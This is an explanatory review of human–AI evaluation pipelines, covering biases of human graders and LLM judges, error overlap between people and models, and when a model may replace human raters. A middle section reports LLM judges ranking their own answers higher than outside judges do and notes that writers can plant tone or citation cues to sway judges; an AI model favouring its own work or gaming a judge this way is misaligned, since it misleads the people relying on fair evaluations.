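# Combining human and AI judgement in evaluation: when a language model should check people rather than replace them

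## What human–AI evaluation pipelines are and how each kind of judge goes wrong

Evaluation means judging the quality, correctness or safety of a piece of work, such as an essay, a scientific paper, a medical case or a chatbot's answer. People used to do nearly all of it, but since about 2023 organisations have given a growing share to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM asked to score, compare or check work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a function with two inputs, the work and any accompanying material, such as a marking scheme or a source document. The output is a verdict, which may be a score for one item, a choice between two, or a written critique.

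A rater is a person or model that gives a verdict. Researchers measure how good a rater is by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels usually come from experts or from several people together.

An organisation can use the same model as a replacement for human judges, where the model's verdict is final, or as a complementary check, where its verdict triggers, informs or corrects a human one. A university that lets a model mark 2,000 essays and publishes the marks has replaced its markers. If people still mark every essay and the model's mark only decides which essays get another look, the university has added a check.

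Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) write in *LLMs-as-Judges* that collaboration between people and models is more reliable than a model working alone, but takes more money, time and coordination. The gain in reliability is not guaranteed, because a person may do better with a model than without one (augmentation) while the pair still does worse than the model alone. Complementarity is a stricter result, in which the person and the model together do better than either one alone. It depends on error overlap, which is the extent to which they get the same items wrong.

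### Four ways to arrange the work

A second reader judges an item without seeing the first verdict. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 5 out of 6 and a model, working only from the essay and the marking scheme, gives it 3. Because of this gap, the essay goes to a senior examiner, who settles the mark in a step called adjudication.

Routing sends each item to the model or to a person, whichever will probably judge it better. A company that screens 1,000 chatbot replies a day for unsafe advice might let the model decide the 850 on which it reports high confidence and give the other 150 to staff. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

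A model can also assist the human rater. For example, before a reviewer writes a report on a scientific paper, a model can list possible errors, such as a sample size that differs between the abstract and the results, and the reviewer checks each one. The reviewer still makes the decision, but risks anchoring, which means being drawn towards a verdict they saw before forming their own.

In the last arrangement, a model scores everything and people also grade a random subset, the human-graded sample. Suppose a model marks 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People then mark a random 300 of those answers. On the 300, the model passed 81% and the people 76%, so the model's pass rate is about 5 points too high and the best estimate for the full set is near 75%. This corrects the average but does not identify which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong.

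### Where human verdicts fail

The most obvious problem with human evaluation is the effort it takes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, point out that each public dataset they used took substantial expert effort to cover a few thousand texts, a number that a deployed system can produce in seconds.

People also disagree with one another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that most work on LLM judges builds on, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbot answers to a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench. On the opening questions, two people picked the same winner 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and they agreed 63% of the time when ties were counted. Much of the disagreement probably came from close calls, since agreement between people and GPT-4 in the same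 study rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened.

The largest body of evidence on tiredness comes from university marking. Canvas, which universities use to collect and grade coursework, lists submissions alphabetically by surname unless the grader changes the setting. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) compared work marked early and late in the queue by the same grader on the same assignment. Later work got lower scores and harsher, less polite comments, and the students who wrote it asked for a regrade more often. The gap between the two ends of the alphabet was 0.6 points out of 100, according to *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (UMSI News, 2024), the university's own account of the study. The gap reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A, which suggests that it came from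 the order of marking rather than from differences between the students.

The researchers suspect that fatigue is the cause, but they have not proved it. Graders may also judge each essay against the ones just before it. The regrade requests are weaker evidence of declining care than they seem, because a lower mark gives students a reason to complain even when the grading was careful.

Authors' names also sway reviewers. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same paper with different author names showing. The share who recommended rejection was 23% when only the prominent author's name appeared, 48% when no name did, and 65% when only the little-known author's name did. Reviewers have a reason to rely on reputation, since it is some evidence of quality and takes far less time to check than an argument. Weaker signs of status seem to have less effect.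 Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists rate abstracts that varied in the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. However, *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors and top universities.

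Chen and colleagues found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges, according to the review of earlier work in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026).

### What the first tests of LLM judges found

Zheng and colleagues named most of the weaknesses in AI judges that researchers still test for. To measure sensitivity to the order of answers, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of answers to a judge in both orders. The answers were nearly equal in quality, which made the test hard. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. They suspected that this bias came from the training data or from the way these models read text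 from left to right, but did not test either idea.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers. It took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original. The copy added no information, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the paper drew no conclusion about this bias.

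The paper became influential because of a reassuring result. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement, and in 34% of cases they were willing to change their vote. Some may have been persuaded by a better argument and others may have deferred to the model, but the results don't show how many did each.

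The 85% figure may also overstate how reliable the judges are, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the two raters agree and p_e is how often they would do so by luck alone. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

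### What current judges still get wrong

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) added more biases to the known list, including a pull towards the majority's opinion and towards certain emotional tones. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues retested most of the list on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and counted how many verdicts per 100 changed, after subtracting those that change anyway when a judge gets the same prompt twice.

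On order, the improvement is large. Swapping the two answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the 2026 models. Other tests show where the problem survives:

- Among the 21 judges of Norman and colleagues, the distance from an even split between first and second place ran from 0.002 to 0.192, the latter roughly a 69–31 split. Two of the most biased judges were also highly repeatable, so a judge that always gives the same verdict may simply be repeating the same mistake.
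- With long documents, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in English, Urdu, Norwegian, Hindi and Yoruba, and on average they favoured the first answer in all five.
- Typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, brought the bias back. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tried had it, at 8 to 24 verdicts per 100.

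Anyone who runs a small or cheap judge, or compares long texts, should therefore still ask in both orders.

Studies differ on how length affects LLM judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two. The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study even marked down padding, and adding it to the better answer changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100. Yet in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical test by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. The most likely explanation is that current judges penalise empty padding but reward answers that cover more ground. Whether that reward is a mistake depends on the task, and the medical study has no finished physician ratings to check it against. Some judges are more influenced by length than people are. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by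 11.3 points more than human raters did. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), raters scored how wordy models were, and the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, against 0.44 for people. Adding more LLM judges does not correct a bias that all of them share.

Tone and citations remain a serious weakness. Rewriting one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed 29% to 38% of the 2026 models' verdicts. Adding an invented citation to the better answer changed 26% to 35%, mostly because the judges now mark such answers down. But the judges may have been right to distrust the citations, which were fake and sometimes implausible, and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear. Famous model names and claims that most people prefer one answer changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts.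 A writer who knows which cues work can plant them on purpose.

Self-preference, which the 2023 data could not settle, now has firm support. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. For every answer, they took the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that had written it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality cancels out. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this gap arises because each outside judge also raises its own answer and so pushes the others down, but by simple arithmetic that accounts for only about an eighth of the effect.

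A plain win rate would have hidden Qwen 3.8 27B's bias toward its own answers. The model placed them above only 18.8% of rivals, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove the bias. It shrank slightly when the researchers revealed the names, so the models are probably responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to a label. Removing the scoring criteria changed little.

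AI judges guess confidently because of how people use them. The prompt requires a verdict, so when the supplied material doesn't settle the question, the model relies on what it learned in training. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials because the solution it was shown misled it, even on problems it could solve separately. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem on its own and was then given that solution for comparison. Stated confidence matches accuracy better in some models than in others. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, one typed decision model was 90% sure on average and right 67% of the time, while the best-calibrated ones were off by about 7 points.

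The remaining weakness is missing information, which even a skilled judge cannot make up for. Kumar and colleagues describe a chatbot that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It had three retrieved passages to work from and replied that they did not allow an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it, three times out of three. Given the passages, the same judge flagged the error at once, because one of them stated a price range per square foot.

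The researchers measured the effect with balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity (the share of defective items that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of sound items that it leaves alone). Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the most expensive judge did worse without the source than the weakest judge did with it. A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single right answer, but news summaries can be good in many ways, and placing a correct summary beside the article undid most of the benefit of having the article. Some newer judges can run code, open files or search for evidence themselves, though You and colleagues find their gains uneven so far.

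### Which weaknesses the other side can cover

| Weakness | Who has it | What can offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and place in the queue | People | The model, if each item goes to it as a separate request |
| Cost and slowness | People | The model |
| Disagreement between raters | People; models less so | The model as a steady second reader, though steadiness is no proof of correctness |
| Sensitivity to answer order | Mainly models, above all small ones and on long texts | A person, for pairs whose verdict flips after a swap |
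| Favouring one's own style | Models | A person, or with less certainty a model from another company |
| Confident guessing | Models | A person with the time and means to look the matter up |
| Sway by authority, such as names and citations | **Shared** | Neither side reliably; hide names and check that citations exist |
| Sway by length, tone and formatting | **Shared** | Neither side reliably; test both with altered copies of the same item |
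| Missing material that the rater never saw | **Shared** | Whichever side has the source; otherwise neither |

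## Checking whether people and models make different mistakes

A person and a model can together outperform the better of the two only if the weaker one is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. When both are wrong, choosing either verdict gives a wrong answer. Discussion could produce an answer that neither had, but if both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, their verdicts match, so there is no reason to discuss them.

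### The four cells and the ceiling

Suppose a model and a group of people judge the same 1,000 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. According to reference labels, the model got 880 right and the people got 800 right. Each answer falls into one of four categories: both right, only the model right, only the people right, or both wrong. The two accuracy figures do not determine how many answers fall into each category.

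If the errors are independent, people are as likely to be wrong on the answers the model got wrong as on the rest. They then get 20% of the model's 120 errors wrong too, which is 24 answers, and get the other 96 right. Someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the people would get 976 of the 1,000 answers right, so the ceiling on combined accuracy is 97.6%. If people and the model are both wrong on 90 answers instead, people can correct only 30 of the model's errors, and the ceiling drops to 91%.

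| Who judges alongside the model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the other side right | Both wrong | Ceiling | Disagreements a referee must settle correctly to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, independent errors | 704 | 176 | 96 | 24 | 97.6% | 65% |
| People, shared errors | 770 | 110 | 30 | 90 | 91% | 79% |
| Coin flips | 440 | 440 | 60 | 60 | 94% | 88% |

The pair reaches its ceiling only if someone knows whom to believe on each item where the two sides disagree. With shared errors, they disagree on 140 answers, and the model is right on 110 of them. A referee who guesses gets half of these right, for 840 correct answers in total, four percentage points below the model alone. To match the model, the referee must pick the right side in 110 of the 140 disagreements, or 79%. In general, if only the model is right on *b* items and only the people are right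 on *c*, the pair beats the model when the referee settles more than *b* / (*b* + *c*) of the disagreements correctly.

A high ceiling can be misleading because it can come from noise. The coin flips carry no information, yet they give a higher ceiling than real people whose errors overlap with the model's, because a coin is right by luck on half of the model's mistakes.

People can easily assume that human and model errors are independent without noticing. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect model can still be a useful safety check in a laboratory. For a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and a model that spots 70%, Radpour multiplies the two miss rates and projects that together they miss only 6%. But if the model overlooks three quarters of the hazards that the researcher overlooks, they miss 15%. Radpour does say that the benefit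 depends on weakly correlated errors. Hazard spotting is also an unusually favourable case, because an alarm from either is enough to prompt a check and nobody has to decide which of them is right. The calculation leaves out the false alarms that this approach produces.

Scores on a scale work a little differently, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If an essay deserves 4, a teacher gives it 5 and a model gives it 3, the average is exactly right although both were wrong. The benefit of averaging depends on the correlation between the errors, ρ. For two equally accurate raters, averaging reduces the mean squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2, which is half when the errors are uncorrelated and zero when they are identical.

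### What experiments have found on average

The best-known evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, combinations scored 0.64 above the person alone, which is augmentation, but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI working alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

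Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

The referee calculation may explain this result. In many of these experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the decision, so the person was also the referee. Someone who is better than the AI overall can safely keep their own verdict most of the time and occasionally adopt the AI's, but a weaker judge does harm whenever they overrule a correct suggestion, and most of the AI's suggestions are correct. This is an interpretation that the pooled averages cannot confirm.

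Doing better with an AI's help than without it is a weak test of combining human and AI judgement. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can pass it by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. It is then unclear why the person is involved, except for legal or ethical reasons.

The average loss may not hold for a pipeline built today, for two reasons. First, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that most of the experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers. Second, the results varied widely. Margondai and colleagues cite an I² of 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

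Newer experiments have not overturned the finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group, puts the loss against the better member at 0.35 and the gain over people alone at 0.53. The 95% interval around the loss runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the older figure of 0.23, so the larger estimate doesn't establish that combinations are getting worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes behind the gain over people came from comparisons that also measured the AI working alone, which is more troubling. Without that measurement, a study can't show whether the people helped or hurt the result.

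One objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most did not use features such as telling participants how each case turned out. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better combined results. The reanalysis compares different studies, which may differ in other ways too, and it concludes that experiments need to vary the feedback directly. The benefit is still plausible, because people choosing between their own judgement and the AI's have no way to get better at it if they never learn which was right.

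### How confidence and correlated errors set the limit

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied a statistical formula for combining human and AI judgements. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

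In their model each rater has a hidden score for every category. The correct category scores higher by an amount *a*, and random noise of size σ blurs the difference, so *a*/σ measures how good the rater is. If two raters are equally good and their noise has a correlation of ρ, the strength of their combined evidence is:

r = (*a*/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. By the formula, adding an equally good machine to a person strengthens the evidence by about 20%, while adding an equally good second person strengthens it by only 8%, because the machine's mistakes differ more from the first person's.

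A gap in ability shrinks that benefit. For unequal raters the formula becomes:

r² = (*a*₁² + *a*₂² − 2ρ*a*₁*a*₂) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

So the weaker rater adds nothing once its *a* falls to ρ times the stronger one's. A partner 40% as strong is useless at a correlation of 0.4, as is one 70% as strong at a correlation of 0.7. Below that point, the weak rater can still help in theory if its ratings are used to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, but no ordinary review panel works that way. The experiment agreed with the theory that the two sides need similar accuracy. But Steyvers and colleagues used an unusual test, which was whether a person and a machine together beat both two people and two machines. In a pipeline with only one person and one model, the combination should be compared with the better of those two.

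Confidence helps because it indicates whom to believe on a particular item. On the most distorted pictures, combining a person's and a machine's verdicts alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's low, medium or high confidence rating raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for each side's habitual errors in each category, accuracy reached 74.8%. Asking reviewers how sure they are takes almost no extra effort, but the formula needed pictures with known answers to determine how much weight to give each kind of confidence.

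*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) covers the harder case where nobody knows how good the AI is at the task. This is common, because getting 1,000 verdicts from a model is much easier than finding out which are correct. In the paper's setup, a person and an AI each make a noisy estimate of a true value. The person knows how reliable their own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the true value.

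If the person did know, almost any new information from the AI would help. Without that knowledge, the person can be sure of a benefit only if:

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sides' errors that the person cannot rule out, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person is willing to assume. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any δ above zero is enough. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the person worse. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the condition holds for an error covariance of up to 0.2. If the person is more skilled and only a quarter is noise, the limit falls to 0.1.

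When the condition fails, the AI may still help, but that isn't guaranteed. A sample of items with reference labels reduces the uncertainty that causes this problem, which is the strongest reason to pay for one. Byun and Wilder compare the pair only with the person alone, so their condition guarantees augmentation (the pair does better than the person) but not complementarity (the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone).

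The real errors of people and GPT-5 were positively correlated, at 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Part of the ForecastBench correlation may come from the questions, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. On ForecastBench, rescaling the human forecasts to match outcomes cut their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts left it at 0.154. Anyone hoping to improve human scores with a model should first check whether simple rescaling gives most of the improvement.

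Byun and Wilder tried to make GPT-5's errors differ from people's by asking it to correct likely human mistakes, argue against the obvious answer or rely on different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation between human and model errors negative. On the survey experiments, asking GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The squared error of GPT-5's own predictions rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined human and GPT-5 predictions fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. So the most accurate model or prompt is not always the best one to combine with human judgement, although the gain here was very small.

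### Measured overlap in three kinds of judgement

The clearest measurement of how people's and models' mistakes differ comes from a study of legal evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed photographs to 136 members of the public and four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL). The photographs were of the kind that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes from six image generators.

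The models tended to make mistakes on the same images. The correlation in whether they were right on an image was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any single model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, a share that would have been about 9.9% if their errors had been independent. The panel, though drawn from three companies, therefore gave much less information than four independent judgements would have. The same problem could affect any scheme where one model checks another, including AI grading of AI-written peer reviews.

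People were right where most models were wrong on 18.8% of images, and models were right where most people were wrong on 10.4%. Both failed on 15.2%, so even a perfect choice between the two would be right on only about 85% of images. The written reasons help explain the difference. One fake showed burnt toast served beside fresh diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. With receipts, people mistook creases and warping for signs of forgery and rejected 51.3% of the real ones.

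The correlation between people and models was weak, but the study had only two or three usable human verdicts per image (2,574 across about 1,000 images). A few noisy verdicts correlate weakly with almost anything, so more people per image might have revealed more overlap.

This case partly answers the question of whom to believe. In 800 decisions on real photographs, the models never called one fake. On average they caught only 44% of the fakes, while people caught 65%. A court could therefore accept a model's verdict of "fake" and send everything else to a person. It would then catch every fake that either the model or the person catches, with no more false alarms than people already raise. Those false alarms are a serious problem, since people called 36% of real photographs fake. The models' stated confidence would have been a bad guide to whether they were right. GPT-5.1 was right 65%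 of the time when it gave its confidence as 5 out of 7, and 29% of the time when it gave 7.

The number of model errors that people can correct also depends on the share of fake images. Six in seven of these images were fake, which gave the models many chances to fail. If only one in 100 were fake, the same models would be wrong on fewer than 1% of all images. People could then correct the models on fewer than 1% of images, but would still mistake about a third of the real ones for fakes.

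Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, give the full four cells for a task closer to peer review. Raters read short research pitches based on published management articles and guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each one. The human side was the majority vote among 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The AI side was a pair of models that the researchers had trained on earlier pitches and their journal tiers. On the 89 pitches where the experts' vote was not tied, the results were:

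| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The models alone scored 62.9% and the experts 41.6%, while the ceiling is 77.5%. The paper calls this substantial complementary signal but adds that the figure does not provide a usable rule for routing pitches.

The experts' and models' errors look almost exactly independent. Independence predicts that both sides would fail on 19.3 pitches, and they failed on 20. The experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches the models got wrong (39%) and on 43% of those the models got right. But the experts may not have known much. They barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.05, and someone guessing at random among four tiers would have been right on about 8 of those 33 pitches. Much of the gap between the models' 62.9% accuracy and the 77.5% of pitches that at least one side got right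 may therefore be luck, which no pipeline can exploit. On the 45 pitches where exactly one side was right, a referee would have to choose correctly 71% of the time just to match the models.

The reference labels are also limited, because a journal's tier is only a rough measure of an article's quality. The models had trained on the same kind of label. General-purpose models without this training averaged 31.1% on the full set of 120 pitches, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

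Combining human and model judgements does not help when one side is far more accurate, even if nobody could have known the outcome in advance. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked raters to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, while the fundraising was still under way. Models compared every pair of projects in both orders. The human raters were 346 managers, whose answers the researchers pooled, and three investors with MBA training.

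The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, while the best investor's reached 0.45. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, better than the investor's but worse than the model's. Csaszar and colleagues call this an augmentation trap, in which having a person make the final check on a stronger model adds noise. Larger groups of people, models or both also fell short of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairing it with another strong model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

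The tournament is weaker evidence against combining in general. It covered only 30 projects, and the researchers used simple voting and averaging rules without trying to work out which projects the investor judged well. The results also show that the better rater depends on what counts as an error. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the outcome, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers mostly went wrong in ranking mediocre projects against one another, which would hardly matter to someone looking for the few big successes.

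### How quickly the stronger side can change

The benefit of combining human and AI judgement depends on which side is stronger, so measurements of it go out of date. In forecasting, this happens quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that regularly compares professional forecasters with automated ones, headlined its results for the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and for the second quarter "Pros Maintain Clear Lead".

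In 2026 the organisation that runs ForecastBench concluded that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The two contests use different questions and different people, so comparing them shows the direction of the change more reliably than its exact speed. Margondai and colleagues find that models in other fields have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or passing it within one or two years.

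According to the theory of Steyvers and colleagues, combining human and model judgements has the most room to help when the two are about equally accurate, provided their errors differ. This near parity may not last. In the worked example, if the model improves from 880 to 940 correct answers while people stay at 800 and the errors remain independent, the number of answers people can rescue falls from 96 to 48. The share of disagreements a referee must settle correctly for the combination to match the model alone rises from 65% to 80%. A human check that improved accuracy with the earlier model can therefore reduce it with the newer one, even if people do as well as before.

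### Measuring overlap on one's own items

None of these figures will transfer reliably to a different task, so anyone planning a pipeline should measure how much human and model mistakes overlap before choosing how to combine the two. This measurement takes a few hundred items and some expert time.

1. Draw a random sample from the real stream of work. A sample of disputed or difficult items makes both sides look worse than they are, and an unrealistic mix of good and bad items can change which side is stronger. Small cells need large samples. If people can rescue 3% of items, a sample of 300 will contain about nine of them, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6% to 5.6%. With 1,000 items it narrows to about 2.1% to 4.3%.

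2. Collect both verdicts separately, before either side sees the other's. Use the prompt, source material and model version planned for the real pipeline, and the kind of reviewer who will do the job. If one person will check each item in practice, do not test a majority vote of five. Ask both sides for their confidence.

3. Get reference labels from other experts, ideally several per item, who have seen neither verdict. If the reviewers being tested also set the labels, their mistakes disappear from the table. Label the items where the two sides agree as well as those where they disagree, because agreement is the only place where shared errors can hide on a yes-or-no question. Then recheck the items that both sides got wrong, since some of them will turn out to have a wrong label.

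4. Fill in the four cells, once for each kind of error. Missing an unsafe answer and flagging a safe one have different costs, and people may be good at rescuing one and useless at the other. For graded scores, calculate the correlation between the two sides' errors as well.

5. Compare the number of shared failures with what independence predicts: the model's errors multiplied by the people's errors, divided by the number of items. Also check how often people are right on the items the model got wrong, and compare that with guessing. In the worked example with shared errors, people rescue 30 of the model's 120 mistakes, or 25%, when a coin would rescue half. That is a sign that the same features mislead both sides. Do this separately for easy and hard types of item, because a mixture of the two makes errors look correlated even when they are independent within each type.

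6. Have a second group of reviewers judge some of the items again. If different people rescue different items each time, the rescues are mostly luck. If they keep rescuing the same ones, people know something the model does not.

7. Look for a sign, visible before anyone knows the answer, that separates the items only people get right from those only the model gets right. It might be either side's confidence, the type of item or the direction of the verdict, as with the fake photographs. Choose the rule on half of the sample and test it on the other half, since a rule picked from a handful of rescued items will often fit them by chance.

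8. Compare the accuracy of that rule on the second half with the accuracy of the better side alone. If the rule does not win, use the better side alone or look for a partner with different errors. If it does, record the model version, the prompt and the date, and repeat the measurement when the model changes.

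## Deciding whether a model may replace a human rater

If the model alone is more accurate than any combination of the model and people, the cheapest pipeline leaves people out. But that accuracy is measured against reference labels, which people usually supply too.

### Where reference labels come from

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using at least three human raters, and experts where possible. With only two, a test can show which person the model resembles more, but there is no group view to compare it with. More raters also make the label more reliable. If each rater is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice.

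Experts can disagree a great deal. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded each answer that six models gave to 413 business questions, which took more than 4,000 hours. Their scores correlated at only 0.29 on a general five-part rubric, but at 0.52 on a checklist of 5 to 10 points that the question's writer had prepared for it. Asking about specific points therefore seems to give more consistent labels.

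How to handle a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If one rater misread the instructions, a third expert can settle it. Other disagreements remain after both raters have explained their verdicts, because the question has no single right answer, as is often the case with whether a joke is offensive. A majority vote would then discard the less common view, so it is better to keep every verdict and report how much the raters agreed.

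Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement. It is read like Cohen's kappa but can handle several raters and missing verdicts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a model as a replacement only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2. In its simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1.

If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues treat that expert's verdicts as correct and compare the model with non-experts. This comparison is useful when an organisation must choose between a model and trained students to rate the remaining items. But it is easy to abuse, because choosing weak non-experts can make even a poor model look good.

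### Standards that change during grading

A person's standard may change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. As the participants graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and changed the list of criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. Several realised that they needed to change earlier grades. Two participants graded outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them discovered rules that were missing from the model's instructions.

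A study of nine people trying a new tool for about an hour cannot show how common criteria drift is, and examiners with a settled marking scheme probably drift less. But drift can make a test of a model misleading. If the first and last labels in a batch follow different rules, a model that consistently applies one rule will look wrong on the items labelled under the other.

One remedy is to grade about 20 items for practice, write down the criteria that emerge, and then start again on new items. Repeating a few early items at the end, without telling the grader, shows whether the grader's standard has changed.

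### When the human label is wrong

Even when a question has a correct answer, the experts may not have found it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made errors on several problems that it had in fact solved. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's answers. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

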